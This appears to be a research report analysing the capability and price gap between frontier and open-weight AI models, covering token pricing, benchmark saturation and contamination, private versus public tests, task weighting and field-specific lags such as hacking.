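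Most buyers don't want the most capable model. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 70 on the Intelligence Index, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 60 or lower, and the median was 44. The models used for programming averaged 51, and those used for translation averaged 32. A lead at the frontier can therefore be worth a lot to some customers and nothing to others. Interconnects describes coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, as the first very large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for more intelligence.

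Usage has since shifted towards open models. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. This needn't mean the premium is disappearing. At the old price ratio of six to one, closed models with 20% of the tokens would still earn 60% of the revenue.

### What the same work costs

CAISI made a more controlled comparison when it tested the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro against that of GPT-5.4 mini. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model it found that was neither significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of the seven benchmarks tested.

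Across the seven benchmarks, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so the relative cost of the two models varied threefold with the kind of work. In the illustration above, half a standard deviation of capability is worth only 25% to 37%, a premium that would be hard to detect in data that vary this much.

Counting only tasks that both models solved is fairer in one way, because it doesn't reward a model for giving up early. But it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers still have to pay. CAISI excluded PortBench because CAISI's cost method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The selection rule excluded expensive models, so the test compares a follower's cost with that of a model of similar ability and doesn't measure what customers pay for frontier models.

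Two specialised tests included frontier models or their prices. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The whole run cost $38.60 with GPT-5.5 and $2.07 with the open-weight GLM-5, and at least one model cheaper than GPT-5.5 matched or beat it. At least one cheaper model also matched or beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $10.29, so an open-weight model isn't always good value.

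*CFAgentBench* (2026) covers financial work for construction companies. Running all forty of its tasks five times cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models. At Anthropic's list prices, the number of tokens DeepSeek-V3.1 used would have cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. This estimate assumes that Claude would need as many tokens, and it leaves out discounts for cached text, which could be large because 97% of the tokens were input and the software resent much of the same text at every step.

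Token prices leave out the cost of unreliable work. On *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 67% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 38% in every one of five attempts. If a company has to pay someone to check and correct the work, a more reliable model may be cheaper overall, even at several times the token price. The benchmark's published results cover only open-weight models, so they don't establish that closed models are more reliable.

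### Reading capability from price

A price gap is an unreliable measure of a capability gap, because prices change for many reasons that have nothing to do with capability. If a frontier company can charge five times as much as a follower, its model is not necessarily much better.

Sellers may set prices for strategic reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, its input price was $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1, at $15. The two models were at most about five points apart on Epoch AI's scale. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because no company could have sold a reasoning model at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That holds only if DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss, which can't be determined from its price list. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. That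 increase could have eliminated the cost advantage CAISI had measured in the spring, without any change in the models' capabilities.

Developers give away model weights partly for strategic reasons. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect a later return. A follower's low price may therefore depend on a policy that its developer could abandon.

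List prices also differ from what buyers pay and what sellers receive. Private discounts probably matter most for the large customers of frontier companies. Cloud marketplaces take a share of sales made through them. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) reports that one company made 47% of its 2025 revenue through these marketplaces and paid about 16% of those sales in fees.

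Competition between hosts lowers the price of open-weight models but has little effect on the price of closed ones. When Nagle and Yue checked OpenRouter, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. We expect competing hosts to push the price of an open model down towards the cost of computing, while the price of a closed model can include a large margin. Part of the price gap is that margin. If OpenAI published GPT-5's weights, the model's price would probably fall sharply even though its capability would stay the same.

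The follower's price also varies by host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts of the same open-weight models and found that more expensive hosts were usually faster, with a typical correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05), though accuracy did differ between hosts. A buyer who picks the cheapest host may therefore get a slower, and sometimes less accurate, version of the model than the one that was benchmarked.

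Companies also pay for what comes with the model. SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its own set of benchmarks, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They said that Anthropic had built better software around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Only the second reason is about capability. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about the challenges, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its survey fits the other evidence that much of the premium pays for convenience and trust.

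Even if we could remove these influences, one gradient might not describe the whole market. A constant gradient in logs means that each extra point adds more dollars to the price of an expensive model. At 3.9% a point, ten points add about $0.48 to a $1 model and $4.77 to a $10 one. The true slope near the frontier may be steeper still, because a company whose model has no equal can charge whatever its keenest customers will pay. Zhu's line is fitted to hundreds of ordinary models, so it is a poor guide to the price of the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that the ratio of output price to input price is higher for more capable models. Their estimate of 3.9% uses only input prices, so it probably understates the premium for models that reason at length.

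Du's finding that the prices of flagship models have hardly fallen over time is weak evidence that the premium at the top is permanent, because Du defines a flagship as a model with an input price above $5 per million tokens. Any model that becomes cheaper than that drops out of the group, so the group's average price can hardly fall.

Results for fixed levels of capability suggest the opposite. The log prices that Gundlach and colleagues tracked fell more than six times as fast in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores as in the lowest, so a premium of the same size would disappear at the top in less than a sixth of the time. A frontier company's lead is therefore probably worth more at launch than Zhu's average gradient implies, and probably loses that value in less than the four to eight months shown in the table.

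## How saturated and contaminated benchmarks distort the gap

Estimates of the gap in points, months and money all start from benchmark scores, which can be a poor guide to ability. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. It is *contaminated* for any model whose training data contained the questions or close copies of them. Saturation makes the capability gap look smaller than it is, while contamination can make it look smaller or larger, depending on whether it raised the scores of follower or frontier models more.

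### When both models score 96%

CAISI tests mathematical ability with problems based on three competitions for high-school students. In July 2026, CAISI published these results, with standard errors, for the frontier model GPT-5.5 and the follower DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Test | Problems | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | 100.0% | 97.1% ± 1.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | 96.4% ± 1.3 | 96.4% ± 1.3 |
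| SMT 2025 | 58 | 98.7% ± 0.7 | 95.7% ± 1.3 |

On CAISI's general scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If that also held for mathematics, and DeepSeek solved 96% of the problems (odds of 24), GPT-5.5 would solve 99.7% (odds of 336). On a test of 55 problems, GPT-5.5 would solve two more than DeepSeek.

Averaged over the three tests, GPT-5.5 leads by 2.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. DeepSeek averages 96.4%, so the models are nearly equal at the low end of that range. At the high end, GPT-5.5 scores 100%, where the odds of a correct answer have no upper limit. These tests therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 is slightly or vastly better at mathematics.

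How saturation affects a lag measured in months depends on how we match models. Suppose the first closed model to score 96% came out fourteen months ago, and a new follower now scores 96% too. A strict look-back matches the follower to that old model and gives a lag of fourteen months, which is too long if the follower's true ability is close to today's frontier. Under Epoch AI's rule for near-ties, the follower matches today's frontier model instead, and the lag is zero.

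SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which developers improve their scores on a benchmark until it saturates, then everyone stops caring about it and moves on to a new one. It finds that the gap between open and closed models also moves in cycles. Some of the apparent catching up late in each cycle may occur only because the leading models' scores can't rise much further.

### Stretching the top of the scale

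The logistic formula behind the capability scales partly corrects for this, because it measures differences in log odds. A rise from 96% to 99.7% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to 93%.

The formula stretches noise near the top just as much. On a 55-problem test, going from 53 correct answers to 54 doubles the odds, which adds 124 points on CAISI's scale, while going from 27 to 28 adds 13. A perfect score has infinite odds, so Zhu entered each one as 99.9%. That number is arbitrary, but a smaller adjustment hardly changed the price index.

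The scales also differ in how much weight they give scores near the top. CAISI's fit uses the result on each task. A question that a model gets right 96% of the time provides only about 15% as much information about its ability as one it gets right half the time, so easy questions have little influence. Zhu's fit uses whole-benchmark scores and assumes the same typical error in log odds at every level, so it treats a score of 98% as just as precise as a score of 50%.

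Errors in the answer key distort the gap more, because they keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. Suppose a frontier model can solve 99.5% of a test's questions and a follower can solve 95%, so their odds differ by a factor of 10.5. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, the models score 96.5% and 92.2%, and their odds seem to differ by a factor of only 2.4. On CAISI's scale, the gap shrinks from 408 points to 149. Someone has to find the bad questions to recover the difference, since more test runs won't help.

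Flawed benchmark questions are common. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the flaws into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, some answer keys subtract the same depreciation every year when it should compound.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of the mistakes that leading models made on older benchmarks. On most of them, more than half of the apparent mistakes came from wrong labels or bad questions, and on one, 93% did. Cleaning another benchmark cut the average number of mistakes per model from 56 to 10. The models still made genuine mistakes, which the faulty questions had made hard to see.

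Hard benchmarks have faulty questions too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviews the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Only 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remain uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version. A developer who saw scores level off on the original might have blamed the models when faulty questions were partly the cause.

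Bad questions alone probably don't explain CAISI's tie on PUMaC. Both models scored 96.4%, the highest score possible if two of the 55 questions were bad, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.7%, so at least one of the problems that the others usually missed probably has a valid answer.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation by comparing the spread of the top five scores on a benchmark with the noise in those scores:

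R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index S is close to 1 when noise could explain the whole spread and close to 0 when the spread is much larger than the noise. The formula calculates SE with the square root of the number of questions, rather than the full number, so that very large tests don't dominate the results.

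The five models in CAISI's July table are almost indistinguishable on PUMaC, where their scores run from 95.5% to 97.7% and S is 0.95, which counts as very high saturation. They are far apart on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, where their scores run from 32% to 71% and S is 0.003, which counts as very low.

Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those under two (43%), but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less likely to be saturated, as were those that experts had written or selected.

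The figure of 29 depends on how saturation is measured. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions in the formula, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Zhu used a stricter definition, under which a benchmark is saturated once half of the strongest models score within five points of full marks. Only three of Zhu's 64 benchmarks met it, and six did with a margin of ten points.

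Keeping the questions private didn't seem to slow saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion. It would not be surprising if this were true, though, because private questions still become easy as models improve, even if models can't memorise the answers.

### Training on the test, and towards it

*Gaperon* (2025) presents a set of French and English language models, including one deliberately contaminated by further training on the test sets of popular benchmarks. That model matched the scores of leading models but did not greatly exceed them. It also improved on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points on the medical test CareQA, and did not get worse on any of them. A good result on a fresh test therefore doesn't prove that a model's other scores are free of contamination.

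A developer can also train towards a test without using any of its questions, for instance by giving the model thousands of similar practice tasks. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Chinese laboratories can keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index if someone can build a training environment that resembles it. American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers later buy the same ones at a steep discount.

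This kind of training is hard to classify because a model that has practised thousands of software repairs may be better at repairing software, in which case its higher score is accurate. The score misleads only to the extent that the skill doesn't carry over to work that looks different from the test.

Contamination and training towards a test affect the measured lag in the same way. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, so 3.5 points equal about three months of progress. If only followers' scores are 3.5 points too high, the measured lag is three months too short. If only the frontier's scores are too high by that amount, frontier models appear to reach each level three months early, and the measured lag is three months too long. If both are inflated equally, the errors cancel out.

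Many people assume that followers focus on benchmarks more than frontier developers do. Lambert presumes that Chinese laboratories do focus on them slightly more, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, but calls it naive to think that overfitting to tests explains how close they are.

Benchmarks with a public and a private half give a fairly direct check on whether public tasks inflate followers' scores more than frontier models' scores, and so far they don't show this. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests whether models can use outside software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open models 3.8. Kimi K2.5 was the only model to do better on the private tasks. Testing only on the public half would have overstated OpenAI's lead over open models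 by 4.6 points. *MCP-Atlas* cautions that it tested few models, and it doesn't treat these differences as evidence of contamination.

Each task in *GIM* (2026) combines several mental skills. The 47 model configurations tested had almost the same estimated ability on its public and private questions, with a correlation of 0.97 and no outliers. But *GIM* was new, so the models had had little chance to train on either set.

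### Private tests against public ones

The best-known evidence on the other side compares different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and a co-author, 2026) collected results on eight private and nine public benchmarks and measured the lag by threshold crossing. From about 110 crossings, it estimated a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

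On both sets of tests, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement suggests that public tests can still show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, even if they understate its size.

Ihle and a co-author think that open developers are failing to remove all benchmark questions from their training data, training towards the tests, or both. They also speculate that the gap is even larger on real work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that are convenient to benchmark, whether or not the questions are public.

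But the private and public tests differed in more than secrecy:

| Problem | Where it arises | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Followers train on or towards public tests more than leaders do | Public tests | Too short |
| The scores behind every open-model crossing on Humanity's Last Exam came from public or developers' own reports | One public test | Probably too short |
| Outside hosts run open models badly | Mostly private tests | Too long |
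| OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems | Two private tests | Too long |
| Testers send ARC's hidden puzzles to closed developers' own servers | Two private tests | Too long |

Sending private test questions to a model's developer partly exposes them, so testers of open models often use another hosting company that promises not to keep the questions. If that company has set the model up with a subtle fault, the model scores lower than it should. Such faults affect open models most, because closed models normally run on their developers' own servers.

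The ARC puzzles are "semi-private". Nobody can download them, but testers must send them to the developer to test a closed model and to an outside host to test an open one. If anyone has trained on leaked puzzles, it is more likely to be a closed developer, whose models would then reach each score earlier than their ability alone would allow. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could have the same effect. Four of the eight private benchmarks have one of these two problems.

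All the problems in the table make private lags longer than public ones, so followers' training on public tests probably explains only part of the four-month difference. If there are no other problems, the true lag is somewhere between the two estimates. The public and private benchmarks also test different kinds of task. All three reasoning benchmarks in the study are private, so their longer lag could come from being private or from testing reasoning.

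Better testing can remove some of these errors. CAISI downloads the weights of open models and runs them on its own servers instead of using outside hosts. It checked this setup by reproducing the developers' own GPQA Diamond scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers.

Small choices can have large effects on scores even when testers run a model on their own servers. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to lay out an answer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A 10% drop is larger than the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on these tests.

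### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own report rated V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This six-month difference could arise without anyone reporting a false score, because a developer can choose which benchmarks to publish after seeing the results and will naturally prefer the flattering ones. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance.

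Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private software test. This looks like a case of a follower doing well on familiar public tests and badly on an unfamiliar private one. To check, we can compare the leaders' advantage over GLM-5.2 on PortBench with their advantage on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, treating each score as a probability of success:

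| Frontier model | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, public test | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, private test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview lead GLM-5.2 by much more on the private test than on the public one, as we would expect if GLM-5.2 had trained towards the public test. Opus 4.8's lead is the same on both. With only one private software test, we can't tell whether this is because Opus 4.8 has benefited from the public test as much as GLM-5.2 has, or because the two tests measure somewhat different skills.

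Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticize CAISI's result for DeepSeek. They point out that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of the gap: CTF-Archive-Diamond, for which CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of the test and estimated the rest; PortBench, which nobody else can run; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. They add that Epoch AI's index has shown a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

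The scores support Brand and Lambert's argument. GPT-5.5 led by 33 to 39 points on the three tests they question and by no more than seven on the other six. But both models scored 90% or more on four of those six, so a large gap in points was impossible there. The three questioned tests also had the most room for a difference to appear.

They also object that CAISI gives every model the same simple software for carrying out tasks. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a model may do much better there. Better software would probably raise the scores of both frontier and follower models, so it's unclear how it would affect the gap. Of the two writers, Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in real ability than Lambert does.

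Another objection is political. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A sceptical reader has reason to question a government's report that its own country's models do best on a test that only the government can run. A tester could favour one side unintentionally by looking harder for setup problems when a home model does badly.

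The strongest reply is that other evidence supports CAISI's findings. A strict look-back on Epoch AI's index also matches DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, and the private benchmarks in Ihle's study, none of which CAISI built, give a lag of 8 to 10 months. Two months after the DeepSeek report, CAISI put GLM-5.2 only six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. An agency trying to make Chinese models look bad would probably have reported a larger gap. Of the three disputed tests, only PortBench belongs to CAISI and is closed to outsiders. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and an independent foundation runs ARC-AGI-2.

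These points make deliberate bias unlikely, but nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for faulty tasks. CAISI has said it plans to publish a detailed description. In July it tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so the hacking scores are for versions that ordinary customers can't use.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinize. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that open benchmarks are easy to reproduce but exposed to contamination, while closed ones protect the questions, and argues that claims needing high confidence require a sealed exam. For comparisons between countries, it would help if people employed by neither government supplied some of the sealed questions.

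### The same ranking with different distances

Private questions can protect new tests from contamination, but any scale that covers several years also depends on old public tests. Zhu checked whether the ten anchor benchmarks worked the same way for older and newer models.

The check comes from educational testing. If two groups of students have equal ability overall but one does better on a particular question, something other than ability is affecting the answers. Similarly, if newer models have trained on an old benchmark, they should score higher on it than their results on other benchmarks predict.

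Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have trained on it. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so they had no earlier group to compare. Zhu's second test instead grouped models by release year and accounted for scores bunching up near the maximum. Zhu could apply it to nine of the anchors, and six behaved differently across the years: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI).

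When Zhu rebuilt the scale without these six, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price index changed much more. The estimated yearly fall in the price of a given capability shrank by 0.51 in logs with single best estimates of capability, by 0.40 with regression calibration, and by 0.17 with plausible scores (interval −0.32 to 0.67).

An invented example shows how a ranking can survive while a price trend changes. A company sells a small model for $1 and a large one for $2. A year later it replaces both with better models at the same prices. Two scales rank the four models identically:

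| Model | Price | Capability on scale A | Capability on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, year 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, year 1 | $2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small, year 2 | $1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large, year 2 | $2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Average capability rises by 1.5 units on both scales. On scale A, the price doubles with each half unit of capability, so this gain equals three doublings, and the price of a fixed capability falls to an eighth. On scale B, the price doubles with each whole unit, so the same gain equals one and a half doublings, and the price falls only to about a third.

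Something similar happened in Zhu's data. Using single best estimates, removing the six anchors barely changed the average gain in capability (from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations) but cut the typical price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48. The gradient fell less with plausible scores because their random error had already flattened it.

The six anchors may not be contaminated. Models from different years differ in more than their training data. Newer models reason for longer, and testers prompt them differently. Developers also supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors but only 19% on the other benchmarks. If they chose flattering settings for these older tests, the anchors would look unusual even if no test questions had leaked.

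Zhu's own results give further reason to doubt the method, because the before-and-after comparison flagged all three anchors it could be applied to. Ihle and the co-author class two of them as private: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and METR's time-horizon measure. Models can hardly have memorised questions that their developers never had, so the method must sometimes pick up differences unrelated to contamination. It can also miss contamination, for example if models from every year trained on the same test.

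The correlation of 0.998 is reassuring for lags in months, because a look-back uses only the order of the models. But small differences decide a lag, and among 496 models a correlation that high still allows a typical model to move about nine places. A follower that moves past even one frontier model can shorten its measured lag by three months, as GLM-5.1 nearly did.

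## How the choice of tasks changes the gap

Even if every benchmark were clean and none were saturated, a follower could match the frontier in mathematics and still be far behind it in hacking. To turn such results into one overall gap, we have to average them:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gaps in n fields, and w₁ to wₙ are the *task weights*, each field's share of the total. The weights add up to one, so G always falls between the smallest gap and the largest. Where it falls in that range depends on the weights someone chooses. Even equal weights reflect a judgment, since they only make sense if every field on the list matters equally, and any field left off the list gets a weight of zero.

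### One pair of models, many gaps

CAISI compared GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. In this table, each score is a model's average over the tests in that field. The last column is the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to DeepSeek's, calculated from these scores.

| Field | Tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lead in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2 | 2.2 |
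| Science | 2 | 87.5% | 82% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Software | 2 | 79.5% | 59% | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| Hacking | 1 | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |

The same scores give very different overall leads:

| Weights | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|
| Equal for each field | 20.0 points |
| Equal for each test | 14.4 points |
| Mathematics and science only | 3.8 points |
| Software and hacking only | 29.8 points |

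CAISI weights the fields equally, and the tests equally within each field. If we weight all nine tests equally instead, mathematics gets a third of the total rather than a fifth, and the lead shrinks by more than a quarter. Mathematics gains weight because CAISI had three sets of competition problems and only one set of hacking challenges, not because of how much mathematics matters.

GPT-5.5's lead in software and hacking is almost eight times its lead in mathematics and science, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. Measured in odds, its average advantage is still about twice as large in software and hacking (3.7-fold) as in mathematics and science (1.9-fold).

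Some of the difference between fields may also come from whether the tests were held out, because both of CAISI's held-out tests are in fields where DeepSeek did badly. The hacking figure is the least certain, since CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from part of the test. If the true score were ten points higher, the equal-weight lead would fall from 20 points to 18.

### Changing the basket

Two months later, CAISI published results for GLM-5.2. Abstract reasoning had gone from the table, and a second hacking test, ExploitBench, had joined it. With equal weights for each field, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 13 points, compared with its 20-point lead over DeepSeek in May. It would be easy to conclude that the best Chinese model had closed a third of the gap. We can check by making the changes one at a time:

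| Comparison | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all five fields | 20.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without abstract reasoning | 16.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 on the same eight tests | 14.4 points |
| GLM-5.2, with ExploitBench added | 12.9 points |

GLM-5.2's better scores account for only about two of the seven points. The other five come from the change of tests.

Changing the weights can even change which model counts as the frontier. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but Mythos Preview won by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 has the higher weighted average only if CTF-Archive-Diamond gets more than 77% of the weight.

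Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand and keeps them fixed until it issues a new version. The same upgrade can look large or small depending on which of the index's tests we pick. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the whole index, but 3 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 16 points higher on CritPt, a test of scientific reasoning.

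A new version of an index can also erase a lead. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 to GPT-6 Astra's 61 on an outdated version of the leading independent index, but the two tied at 53 on the current one. This is presumably the Intelligence Index, since the tied scores match those on its version 4.3.

### Weights that nobody chose

On a fitted scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, nobody sets the weights directly. They follow from how well each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The arithmetic is simplest in the version that Zhu uses, where the errors in log odds are equally large on every benchmark. Suppose we already know each benchmark's difficulty δₖ and slope αₖ. A model's score sₖ on benchmark k then gives an estimate of its ability:

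tₖ = δₖ + log(sₖ / (1 − sₖ)) / αₖ

The ability that best fits all the scores is a weighted average of these estimates, and each benchmark's weight is proportional to αₖ². A benchmark with twice the slope counts four times as much. Epoch AI's slopes are 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so by this formula ARC-AGI would count nearly seven times as much as WeirdML. (Epoch AI fits its index differently, so its actual weights will not be exactly these.)

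Giving more weight to benchmarks with steeper slopes makes statistical sense, because they estimate general ability more precisely. But if scores on a benchmark of an unusual skill don't rise much with general ability, that benchmark has a shallow slope and gets little weight, however valuable the skill is. If followers are weak at that skill, the overall gap will hardly show it.

Fields with many benchmarks also count for more than fields with few. Zhu's scale includes two benchmarks designed to measure economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but they have scores for only eleven and twelve models. Zhu notes that they therefore have little influence.

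Epoch AI's separate scales for individual fields can rank models differently from its general index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software scale. A buyer who wanted a model for programming and looked only at the general index would choose Astra, even though Fable scores higher on software.

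### Weighting by use

Price statisticians usually weight products by how much people spend on them. A rise in the price of bread affects a household index more than the same percentage rise in the price of saffron, because people spend more on bread. Choosing these weights raises the same problem as choosing weights for tasks. Zhu's main price index counts every listing equally because no public spending data cover the whole period.

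For 2025, Zhu tested the effect of weighting on 56 models for which the Internet Archive had preserved OpenRouter usage data. With equal weights, the quality-adjusted price of these models fell by 1.94 a year in logs (95% interval 1.05 to 2.80), or about sevenfold. When Zhu weighted the models by their share of tokens, it fell by 3.07 a year (1.70 to 4.06), or about 22-fold. The matched-model index for the same models rose under both weightings, so it did not show the decline in this sample.

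The two intervals overlap a good deal, and Zhu relies only on the direction of the change. Selecting these 56 models may have affected the rate as much as weighting them did. Zhu's main index fell at a rate of about 0.88 a year over 2025, less than half the unweighted rate for the subset, although Zhu also used a different estimator for the subset. Leaving out the models with no recorded usage is also a form of weighting, because it gives them a weight of zero.

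Closed models had a larger share of OpenRouter's revenue than of its tokens, so weighting the index by spending instead of tokens would shift it further towards expensive models. Nobody has shown whether this would make the decline faster or slower.

### Lags in single fields

Several groups have measured lags in one field at a time. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, as did the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed its successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's hacking scale. Epoch AI also tests spatial reasoning with photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task that models can handle, and *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's coding scores.

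| Field | Follower | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, summer 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, long tasks | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, summer 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Spatial reasoning | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
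| Task length | Open models | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Coding | Best open-weight models | Dborin, mid-2026 | 1 to 2 months |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at four months that spring. The spatial figure comes from a test of only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, so each photo counts for 1.7 percentage points. Frontier scores on the test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

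The hacking estimates differ less than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's hacking scale, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). But part of the six-to-seven-month gap built up after GLM-5.3 came out. SemiAnalysis was already discussing the model on 21 August, eight weeks before Lee and Barry published their result. GLM-5.3 was therefore at most about five months behind when it was released, which is close to what CAISI and UK AISI found for GLM-5.2. Lee and Barry's scale is also based on little data, with some scores coming from only a few tests.

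GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 25 points in hacking, more than in any other field CAISI tested, yet its hacking lag was two months shorter than its overall lag. This happened because the frontier advanced unevenly. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. A follower just below such a jump can be many points behind the frontier but only a few months behind it. The lag will grow if followers take long to make the same jump, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will.

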